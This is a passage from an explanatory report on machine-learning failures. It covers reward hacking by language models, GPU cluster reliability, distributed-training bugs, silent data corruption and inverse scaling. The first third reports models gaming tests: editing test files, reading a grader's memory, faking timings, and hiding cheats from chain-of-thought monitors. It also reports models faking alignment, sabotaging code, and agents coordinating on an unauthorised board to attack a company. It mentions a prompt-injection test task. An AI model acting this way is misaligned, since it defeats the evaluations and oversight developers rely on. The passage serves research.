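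The other slip involved the reasoning, known as a chain of thought, that many recent language models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any product. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking rose by 26% and the percentage of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

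Suppose the model committed 1,000 hacks at the start and didn't mention 112 of them. If hacks increased in line with the suspicious features, there were 1,260 by the end, and about 459 went unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks had roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks had fallen only from 888 to about 801. A developer who tracked the vocabulary alone would have concluded that hacking had more than halved. In a comparable run without the misplaced penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

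Both errors fit Humbatova and colleagues' class for faults in the loss function, but the 2019 error was much easier to notice. Anyone who read a page of that model's output would have known that something was wrong. The 2026 fault improved the evidence that a developer would check, which makes it an unusually difficult silent bug to catch.

Google's accident involved a danger that was already known, but programmers can know about a class of fault and still connect a penalty to the wrong text. OpenAI researchers had reported in *CoT Monitoring* in March 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could have a similar effect, teaching it to cheat without writing those thoughts down. Google gave its own case as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating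 inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for the same kind of mistake.

### Language models since 2025

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks, measuring success with automated tests. The models found ways around the tests, and *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* recounts several cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test file so that every test would pass. OpenAI's o3 searched the grading program's memory and retrieved the answer the program had already computed. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 disabled a step that makes the clock wait for the graphics processor to finish, so the program seemed to take almost no time.

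The o3 cases come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In June 2025 it reported that o3 had hacked 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks but only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a set of more varied software tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the full scoring code in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was what the user would have wanted, and it said no every time. Unlike the boat, which had no way to represent what OpenAI wanted, o3 could describe the intended goal correctly and still pursue the measured one.

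In November 2025 Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could affect a model's behaviour well beyond those tasks. Its researchers took a model that had completed only the first stage of training and told it about ways to cheat, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its products. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and fake agreement with its developers' aims. When it worked as a programming agent on the study's own code, it sometimes tried to sabotage the code. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations but left much of the bad behaviour in agent tasks.

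The researchers had told the model how to cheat, so the study does not show how often such effects arise unprompted. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to repeat the study with open models and tools. The models reliably learned to hack, and some tests then found seriously bad behaviour, but others found little or none. In some runs, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model led to a model that cheated while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. The penalty did not specifically target the reasoning, so hidden cheating can arise without a coding error like Google's.

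### Capability or training choices

An early comparison suggested that stronger models cheat more, as we would expect if capability drove reward hacking. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. Its stronger successor, o3, won no games honestly but successfully hacked the game in 88% of runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board.

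Newer tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. The tests measure hacking skills by having models break into a simulated system while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. That is a reasonable guess, but the lack of a trend among a limited number of models cannot by itself identify the cause. AISI also used another language model to spot the cheating and regards its figures as lower bounds, so stronger models may have appeared to cheat less partly because they hid more of it.

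The widest range of results comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public tests by an AI security company. It measures reward hacking as the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the figures in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest figures. Comparing models from the same developer shows how much reward hacking has changed since the chess test.

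| Test | Developer | Earlier model | Later model or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess test | OpenAI | o1-preview: 36% | o3: 88% |
| Gray Swan | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Gray Swan | Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 models: 8.0% to 19.5% |

The later models in Gray Swan's test cheated much less than the earlier ones, so greater capability cannot be steadily raising the rate. But the comparison does not separate capability from training, because developers change both with each release. A stronger model may also cheat less because it can do more of the tasks honestly, whereas o3 could not beat Stockfish by playing fairly. The exact ranking deserves little weight, because Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is wide enough to change its place among the leaders. The interval is still far too narrow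 to explain the gap to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Experiments that change the training while keeping the model's capability about the same are more informative. Google's misplaced penalty changed how openly a model cheated. In Anthropic's 2025 study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider bad behaviour, even though the model went on cheating. Pan's experiments instead changed capability while keeping the objective the same, and capability made a large difference. Most plausibly, capability determines which loopholes a system can find, and training largely determines whether it uses them.

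How often a model cheats also depends on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents based on six leading models could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any work to see. Of those who then saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A single percentage can't describe a model's tendency to cheat if seeing a teammate's work changes it this much.

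### What the early examples foretold

The early collections suggested that wrong objectives would remain a problem, and they have. Every case here fits the class, but the class was broad enough to make that likely, and it has since widened. Gray Swan includes cases where an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected. Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This failure doesn't depend on a loophole in a score, and a strict reader of the early lists might have classed it as a side effect.

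The early examples predicted the form of later failures better than one might expect from a collection of anecdotes about games. The repair system that deleted its answer file closely resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet editing its tests, and OpenAI warned about unnatural regions of high reward six years before Gao and colleagues measured the effect. A team that took the old stories seriously in 2020 would have kept the tests, the answers and the clock out of the model's reach, which would have blocked several of the hacks of 2025. It would have had no reason to protect the model's written reasoning from the reward, because the agents in those stories did not write any. Those agents also learned to cheat alone and on the task they were given, so there was little sign that cheating might spread to other kinds of behaviour or from one agent to another.

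The recorded cases could not show how often these failures occurred, because people recorded the runs that went wrong in interesting ways and not the thousands that went as planned. Better records might not have helped much, since o3's rate differed about 43-fold between two sets of tasks in the same report.

OpenAI called the circling boat "harmless and amusing" but warned that the same kind of mistake could lead to dangerous actions. OpenAI was right about the direction of change but did not predict how far or how fast it would go. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and according to Faisal they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test.

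Most incidents are far milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, unverified and labelled by a language model. Of these, 78.8% are rated negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Only 6.0% are labelled as reward hacking, and the share is still below 10% when test tampering and metric faking, which the site counts separately, are included. Users complain much more often about agents that did more than they were asked to do, which no one would have expected from a list of loopholes in games.

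## Training runs on thousands of processors

The catalogues of machine learning bugs compiled up to 2020 include almost no hardware failures. The GPU class in Humbatova and colleagues' catalogue covers only misuse of GPUs. A single GPU is unlikely to fail during a run of a few days, but in the largest training runs something breaks every few hours. Simple arithmetic can forecast how often this happens better than it can forecast most other kinds of failure, though not always well.

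### Why one fault can stop every processor

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of one of the GPUs that trained it. A single GPU would also need about 2,400 years to do what 16,384 GPUs did in 54 days of training.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the work during the main stage of training. Each copy of the model ran on 128 GPUs, in sixteen groups of eight. Each group handled some of the layers, and its eight GPUs shared the arithmetic within those layers. On 16,384 GPUs, 128 copies ran side by side on different text. After each step the copies combined their weight adjustments, so they all started the next step with the same weights.

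If one GPU stops, the other 127 working on the same copy of the model cannot finish the step, and the other 127 copies wait for that copy's adjustments. Engineers usually have to stop the whole job, replace the faulty server, and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved record of the weights and training state. Any work since the checkpoint is lost.

A GPU that slows down without failing can also delay a training run considerably. If one of 1,000 servers takes 20% longer over each step, a job that uses all of them takes 20% longer, whereas the average job would take only 0.02% longer if each server ran its own. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed completion by about 35% on average. Another study it cites attributes most slowdowns to unevenly divided work, so a slow server is not always faulty.

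### What failed in the early clusters

Microsoft researchers studied failures on a shared cluster called Philly before runs of this size were common. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) covers 96,260 jobs, most of them small, and reports that 17.2% of all the jobs ended unsuccessfully. Most failures came from users' mistakes. The most common failure was running out of ordinary memory, and many of those cases came from one engineer who submitted a series of jobs with the same problem. Mistakes like these usually stopped a job within minutes, but when programs on different servers lost contact with each other, the job had typically been running for 23 hours.

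Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) sorted 4,960 failures from the same platform into 20 categories in *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs*. They are a different group from the one that catalogued TensorFlow bugs in 2018. *Rise of Distributed Deep Learning Training in the Big Model Era* (2021) reports that 48% of these failures came from a program's interaction with the platform rather than its own logic, mostly because the platform differed from the developer's computer. A catalogue of failures on people's own machines would have left out many of these.

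By 2023 language models had changed which failures accounted for the most GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines six months of work on two clusters at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data centre. The two clusters have 4,704 GPUs in total. The table compares selected failures from Philly and Acme. GPU time is the hours a job ran before failing, multiplied by the number of GPUs it used.

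| Cluster | Failure | Share of failures | Share of failed jobs' GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Ordinary memory ran out | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Philly | Checkpoint could not be saved, or servers lost contact | 6.2% | 31.7% |
| Philly | GPU memory error | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Acme | Mistake in a script | 73.4% | 3.2% |
| Acme | Any infrastructure failure | 10.9% | 82.1% |
| Acme | GPU memory error | 0.5% | 11.0% |

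Both clusters had many failures that took up little GPU time and a few that took up a lot. But GPU memory errors had a share of GPU time about 200 times larger at Acme than at Philly, so someone who used the Philly figures to plan for Acme would have ignored them. Faulty links between GPUs in the same server took up even more GPU time at Acme, accounting for 30% of it with 2% of failures.

The comparison is rough, because the records from one of the two Acme clusters cover only the long first stage of training, where hardware failures are most common. GPU time also overstates the loss, since a job that fails after three days may have saved a checkpoint half an hour earlier. Heat also contributed to Acme's hardware failures, many of which occurred in July 2023, when training some of the smaller models raised the server room's temperature by about 5°C. The failures became much less frequent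 after the team improved the cooling.

### Extrapolating from Llama 3

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, about one every three hours. It attributed roughly 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, GPU memory 72 and software bugs 54. With 16,384 GPUs running throughout, the failure rate is easy to calculate:

54 days × 24 hours × 16,384 GPUs ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

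21.2 million / 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption

If each GPU adds the same risk regardless of how many others there are, a job on N GPUs should run for about 50,700 / N hours between failures. This can be checked against other runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for BLOOM, Acme and ByteDance's MegaScale, *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs, and Lablup reports on the cluster that trained the Solar Open model in late 2025.

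| Run or cluster | GPUs | Forecast from Llama 3 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1.3 a week | 1 to 2 a week |
| K2 | 480 | 1.6 a week | Almost every week |
| Solar Open | 504 | 13 in 55 days | 17 in 55 days |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | One every 2 days | One every 1 to 2 days |
| MegaScale | 12,288 | 41 a week | Over 100 in several weeks |

The forecasts hold up well, considering that the runs used several generations of hardware. Some of the agreement is due to vague reporting, and the teams did not all count the same things. The 17 events on the Solar Open cluster include five described as "others", such as drops in performance, which Meta might not have counted. Both 17 and the 12 that remain without them are compatible with an average of 13, because chance alone would typically move the count by three or four.

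At 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives a failure every 30 minutes. Lablup cites Erben and colleagues, who estimated the same interval from current GPU failure rates. If those rates came from Llama 3, their estimate doesn't independently confirm the formula's result. *MCCL* (2026) cites another estimate of just under half an hour, but it counts only broken network links and assumes that each link lasts five years on average. Meta attributed 35 of its 419 interruptions to network switches or cables, a rate per GPU more than ten times lower than that estimate implies, so the estimate's similarity to the formula's result is a coincidence.

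Part of the Llama 3 run used only 8,192 GPUs. If the 54 days included some of that part, the true failure rate per GPU was up to twice as high. The definition of a failure can change the rate much more. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or one every three and a half minutes. The formula predicts about 400. Not all of these failures can have stopped the job, because ByteDance also reported that 97% of the time went into productive training.

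Failure totals carried over between clusters better than the mix of failure types did. In a taxonomy from ByteDance that Lablup reproduces, GPU memory errors make up 38.9% of failures and errors in the links between GPUs make up 1.7%. On the Solar Open cluster, memory accounted for two of the 17 failures and links for five. Differences in monitoring explain some of this discrepancy, since Lablup relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas GPU memory was the second most common cause of interruptions at Meta.

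### A job that failed too often

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta, far less than the 49 or so hours the same formula predicts. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes this figure alongside 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The two figures suggest that a job with 16 times as many GPUs fails only three times as often.

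Kokolis and colleagues studied 11 months of data from two research clusters, and their failure rates don't support the 7.9-hour figure for 1,024-GPU jobs either. For jobs on more than 128 GPUs, they report 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on one cluster and 2.34 on the other. A 1,024-GPU job uses 128 servers, so it should average about 29 hours between failures on the first cluster and 80 on the second. They also report an interval of around ten hours for jobs four times as large, which is longer than 7.9 hours even though larger jobs should fail more often.

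One possible cause is a 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times, perhaps because of one persistent fault. The formula assumes that failures are independent. But 35 extra failures could reduce the average from 29 hours to 7.9 only if all jobs of this size had run for about 380 hours in total, or around a quarter of one percent of the GPU time in the study. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used over half of the time on each cluster, so the 1,024-GPU jobs almost certainly ran for much longer.

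The failure rate also changed over time, from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days on the first cluster. At the highest rate, a 1,024-GPU job would last about 11 hours, so the figure of 7.9 hours could be nearly right if most of these jobs ran when the failure rate was high. The team also found 40 persistently faulty servers, which it called lemon nodes, and these may have contributed. Removing them cut the percentage of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. A combination of these causes seems plausible, though the 7.9 hours may also be a mistake.

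The kinds of failure also changed within the year. A driver bug dominated in late 2023, problems connecting to file storage in the spring of 2024, and faulty network links that summer. Some of the increases came from new automatic checks that detected failures that had probably been happening all along.

Engineers can also lower the failure rate. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after the team dealt with recurring problems. Newer hardware may raise the rate. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) predicts that systems that link more GPUs closely together will fail more often because they have more memory and more cables.

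### When the usual remedy stops being enough

Restarting from a checkpoint works at any scale, but it becomes less efficient as failures become more frequent. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost to each failure but takes up more training time. Kokolis and colleagues give an approximation for the fraction of time that a job spends on useful training:

useful fraction ≈ (1 − (r + t/2) / M) / (1 + s/t)

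M is the average time between failures, r is the time a restart takes, s is the time needed to save a checkpoint, and t is the interval between checkpoints. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, or t/2. The best interval is roughly √(2sM). The table applies this to the Llama 3 failure rate with five-minute restarts.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Useful time, 5-minute saves | Useful time, 10-second saves |
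|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 94% | 99% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 77% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 43% | 74% |

The approximation is unreliable for the slower saves at 100,000 GPUs, because each failure then wastes a large part of the time before the next one. A team with 1,024 GPUs would still have little reason to improve a method that wastes 6% of its time, but the same method would be impractical with 100,000. Faster saving solves much of the problem. Acme's engineers, for instance, copied the model to ordinary memory and wrote it to storage in the background while training continued. With faster saving, restarts cause most of the remaining loss at 100,000 GPUs, so the next improvement would be to replace a broken server without stopping the others.

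Automation made the Llama 3 run manageable. Meta kept the run productive over 90% of the time, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Smaller clusters had the same class of failure and used the same basic remedy, but making it work at this scale took a lot of new engineering.

### Bugs in the software that links processors

Developers usually rely on a framework such as DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM or Colossal-AI to split a model across GPUs and coordinate their work. Two groups have classified bugs reported for these three frameworks on GitHub. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, sorted 849 reports into 34 symptoms and 28 root causes. They left out bugs that required a change to the framework's code. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference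 Frameworks*, instead studied 308 bugs that developers had fixed with such a change.

Ma and colleagues judged that 45.1% of the symptoms were unique to distributed frameworks and would not occur in general-purpose ones. Their figures for individual stages show that this is a percentage of reports, not of the 34 classes. The proportion was highest, at 95%, for setting up communication between devices, which a program on one device does not need to do. But this stage accounted for only 9% of all reports. Nearly two thirds of the reports unique to distributed frameworks came from training and evaluation, where splitting a model across devices can exhaust a GPU's memory or slow the work down.

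The causes are more familiar than the symptoms. Yu and colleagues found that the most common causes were misuse of the API, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation and failure to check a necessary condition. Incompatible versions also caused trouble, as they had for TensorFlow users. Ma and colleagues found that managing versions and dependencies resolved 37% of the issues. That percentage would probably have been lower if their study had included bugs in the frameworks' own code.

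Even when a new fault fits an old class, the class can give little information about it. One version of Colossal-AI had a default setting that grouped data into batches of 12 terabytes for sending between servers. The developers later changed it to 12 megabytes. This fault would fit the earlier catalogues' class of wrong settings, but a reader could not have learned from them which setting to check.

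Yu and colleagues also added four causes that come from distributing work across machines: faults in allocating resources, communicating between servers, handling tensors spread across devices, and timing simultaneous processes. In one timing fault, a process cleared a shared store of weight adjustments while others were still using it. Anyone who knew the plans for the next system could have predicted this class, as with IBM's timing faults.

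These bugs are harder to find in small tests than their class is to predict. DeepSpeed failed while preparing to train a large model on eight GPUs in a machine with 1,024 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Another user tried to reproduce the failure with less hardware, but the program got stuck for an hour without producing the error. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that slowed a run on 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. A team that found such a problem only in the full run would pay for all 60 servers while it looked for the cause.

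### Silent data corruption

A faulty processor can keep running and produce wrong results without signaling an error. This is called silent data corruption. It resembles a silent bug in software, except the same code gives the right result on a healthy processor, so reading the code won't reveal the fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large training runs to defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

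The damage depends partly on which bit (a one or zero in the stored number) is wrong. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, a small error that training can usually absorb. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If that number enters one copy's weight adjustments, averaging over 128 copies still leaves it enormous, and every copy then receives the same bad update. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports both brief jumps in the loss and lasting changes to the weights after faults were introduced deliberately.

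Silent data corruption caused six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions (1.4%), or about one every nine days. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that Google reported such corruption occurring every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At Llama 3's rate of one event per 3.5 million GPU-hours, a single GPU would have one about every 400 years, a 504-GPU cluster one every ten months, and a 100,000-GPU cluster one every 35 hours. The early catalogues therefore had almost no chance of including it, although the fault is not specific to large models.

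These rates include only detected corruption. Kokolis and colleagues did not study undetected corruption, and say that in their experience it rarely led to complaints from users. But users may not recognise it, since a model can turn out slightly worse for many other reasons. Engineers often look for sudden jumps in the training signals, which works for a number like 1.7 × 10³⁸. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that the largest immediate errors are not necessarily the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates and do lasting damage.

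## Weaknesses that persist, reverse or disappear as models grow

Hardware failures grow roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs, so engineers can learn a good deal about failures in a large cluster from a small one. A model's mistakes are harder to predict from those of a smaller model. Most become rarer as models grow, but some become more common, and others become more common for a while and then nearly vanish.

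### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues held a public contest to collect examples, which they describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions and showed how OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of one model series. Across all these models, training compute ranged over about five orders of magnitude.

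The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize of $100,000, largely because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter outside a test. The questions were fair, since hired workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of larger models doing worse on some tasks. A model may have a strong prior, which means it tends to follow memorised text over the instructions in the prompt. When asked to end the quotation "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". A model may also imitate common human mistakes in its training text. It may do an easier task that resembles the real one, called a distractor task. Finally, the prompt may contain correct worked examples that also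 fit a wrong rule.

The task called hindsight neglect has misleading examples of this kind. The prompt describes ten bets and states whether each person was right to take it. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He loses, and the answer given is no. Then comes the real question. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, so the bet's average result is

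0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

David gets lucky and wins $5. He was still wrong to bet, so the correct answer is no.

All ten examples fit both the rule "a bet is right if its average result is positive" and the rule "a bet is right if the person won". The two rules give different answers only on the final question. Small models could use neither rule and scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Larger models picked up the rule about winning and scored below 50%. Accuracy fell through three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 then answered every question correctly.

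### Weaknesses that larger models lost

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks from the original contest on four sizes of PaLM, a Google language model. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose in a U-shaped curve, and on one it improved throughout.

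| Task | What the model had to do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase in a new way | Strong prior | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a symbol with a new meaning | Strong prior | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command without obeying it | Strong prior | Inverse |
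| Modus Tollens | Judge a simple logical argument | Imitation | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Distractor | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
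| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Misleading examples | Improving |

Wei and colleagues suggest that distractor tasks explain the turn. On a question with two possible answers, let t be the fraction of cases in which the model does the real task correctly and g the fraction in which it guesses. In the remaining cases it does the distractor task and gets the answer wrong. Then

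accuracy = t + g/2

A small model that always guesses scores 50%. Suppose a medium model does the real task in 10% of cases, guesses in 20% and does the distractor task in 70%, so it scores 20%. A large model that does the real task in 90% of cases and the distractor task in the rest scores 90%. The medium model has the lowest score but is more capable than the small one, since it has learned to do something consistently. A score far below chance can therefore be a sign that improvement is near, though the score doesn't show how near.

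This account is plausible, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. They also propose a possible distractor for each of the eleven tasks, so the idea could fit almost any curve. The contest's own classes were not much help in forecasting. Two of the four distractor tasks reversed, and the tasks with a strong prior also split evenly. Only the two tasks with misleading examples behaved as McKenzie and colleagues thought likely, and two tasks are weak evidence.

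A U-shaped curve also doesn't mean that a task is solved. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 later got almost every Modus Tollens question right and did well on Into the Unknown, where PaLM's performance had still been falling as the models grew. But on Memo Trap, one of the supposedly U-shaped tasks, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Hindsight neglect and the failure on Modus Tollens are probably the best examples of weaknesses that disappeared in larger models, though GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in more than size.

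Performance can also improve as models grow and then get worse. In the Prompt Injection task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences, one of which was a command to ignore the earlier instructions. The smallest models could not copy the sentences, medium-sized models could, and the largest began to obey the command. Their improved ability to follow instructions created the weakness, and a test that included only small and medium-sized models would have missed it.

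### Changing the prompt instead of the model

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary tests of 19 models that accept both images and text, drawn from four families of open models. They sorted 29,386 questions by topic and, on topics with at least 20 questions, counted each case where a smaller model answered at least five more correctly than a larger model from the same family. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Few reflected a steady decline, since 87% of the affected curves of performance against model size went both up and down. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in three of the families, the smaller one won by that margin in 9 of 666 comparisons.

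The group then asked both models in each case to reason step by step. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, and the larger one moved ahead in 101. The larger models' gains from reasoning explain only part of this change. In 251 cases the smaller model became less accurate, which narrows the gap even if the larger model doesn't improve. The researchers had also picked these cases because the gap was large, and some of those gaps were due to chance and would not recur in a second test with a new prompt.

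Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 language models on 1,485 problems and found 115 (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion weights beat those with 70 billion or more. He attributed the large models' failures to writing too much. He retested seven models on these problems, with and without a request for a short answer. The request raised the large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points and reduced the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. It also made the large models more accurate than the small ones on problems from two of the five tests, one of school mathematics and one of science. It made no real difference on BoolQ, a test of questions about a passage of text.

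The effect is large enough to take seriously, but the details are poorly supported. The two reversals rest on only 13 and 11 problems, and two of the four "large" models in the second experiment fall below Hakim's threshold of 70 billion weights. A reworded prompt that didn't mention length would have shown how much of the improvement came from brevity. Still, Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in PaLM. Adding a single solved example to the prompt eliminated inverse scaling on all four remaining tasks, so a trend measured with one prompt may reflect the prompt more than the models.

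### How many sizes a trend needs

Scores from two model sizes nearly always appear to show a trend, because one will be higher. With more sizes, a pattern is less likely to arise by chance. If size has no effect on a task and the scores differ only by chance, all k! orders of the scores at k sizes are equally likely. Only one of them declines at every step, while 2^(k−1) − 2 fall and then rise.

| Number of sizes | Chance of a steady decline | Chance of a U shape |
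|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 4% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.3% |

A reasonable minimum is five model sizes to establish a steady trend and six to establish a reversal. With four sizes, a search of 100 tasks would produce about four false declines by chance. Wei and colleagues had only four sizes and found a U shape in six of their eleven tasks, where chance alone would produce about three. Most of their datasets were large, so random variation in the scores is an unlikely explanation. But four models can also differ in ways unrelated to size, and the smallest PaLM model was added later and trained on relatively little text.

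Testing only a few model sizes can be badly misleading, as one of Saxena's examples shows. On questions about the mechanics of materials, the eight models in the InternVL family, from smallest to largest, scored 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28%. Testing only the second to fourth models would suggest inverse scaling, testing only the fourth to seventh would suggest steady improvement, and comparing only the smallest and largest would suggest that size made no difference. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/29, so there may have been as few as 29 questions. With 29 questions, chance would typically move each score by about nine points, compared with about three points with 300.

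A trend measured across many model sizes may still not continue beyond the largest. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight sizes of the Pythia model at eight stages of training. On the Resisting Correction task, further training eventually hurt the largest model, with 12 billion weights, but none of the others, so tests of the seven smaller models would not have predicted the decline. In the Anthropic series that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the same decline appeared only at 52 billion weights, so the threshold in one family can't be inferred from the threshold in another. The simulated traffic agents of Pan and colleagues also changed their behaviour abruptly at a certain size. One good safeguard is to predict the largest model's score from the smaller ones before testing it. If that prediction fails, there is little reason to trust a prediction about a model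 that doesn't exist yet.

### A weakness that training controls

Size isn't always the main influence on a weakness. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the percentage on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

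These are all leading models, so a general lack of ability can't easily explain a fifteenfold difference. Training probably can. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and honesty earns nothing. A model that trains on such scores learns to guess. If a wrong answer instead costs a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns

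p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

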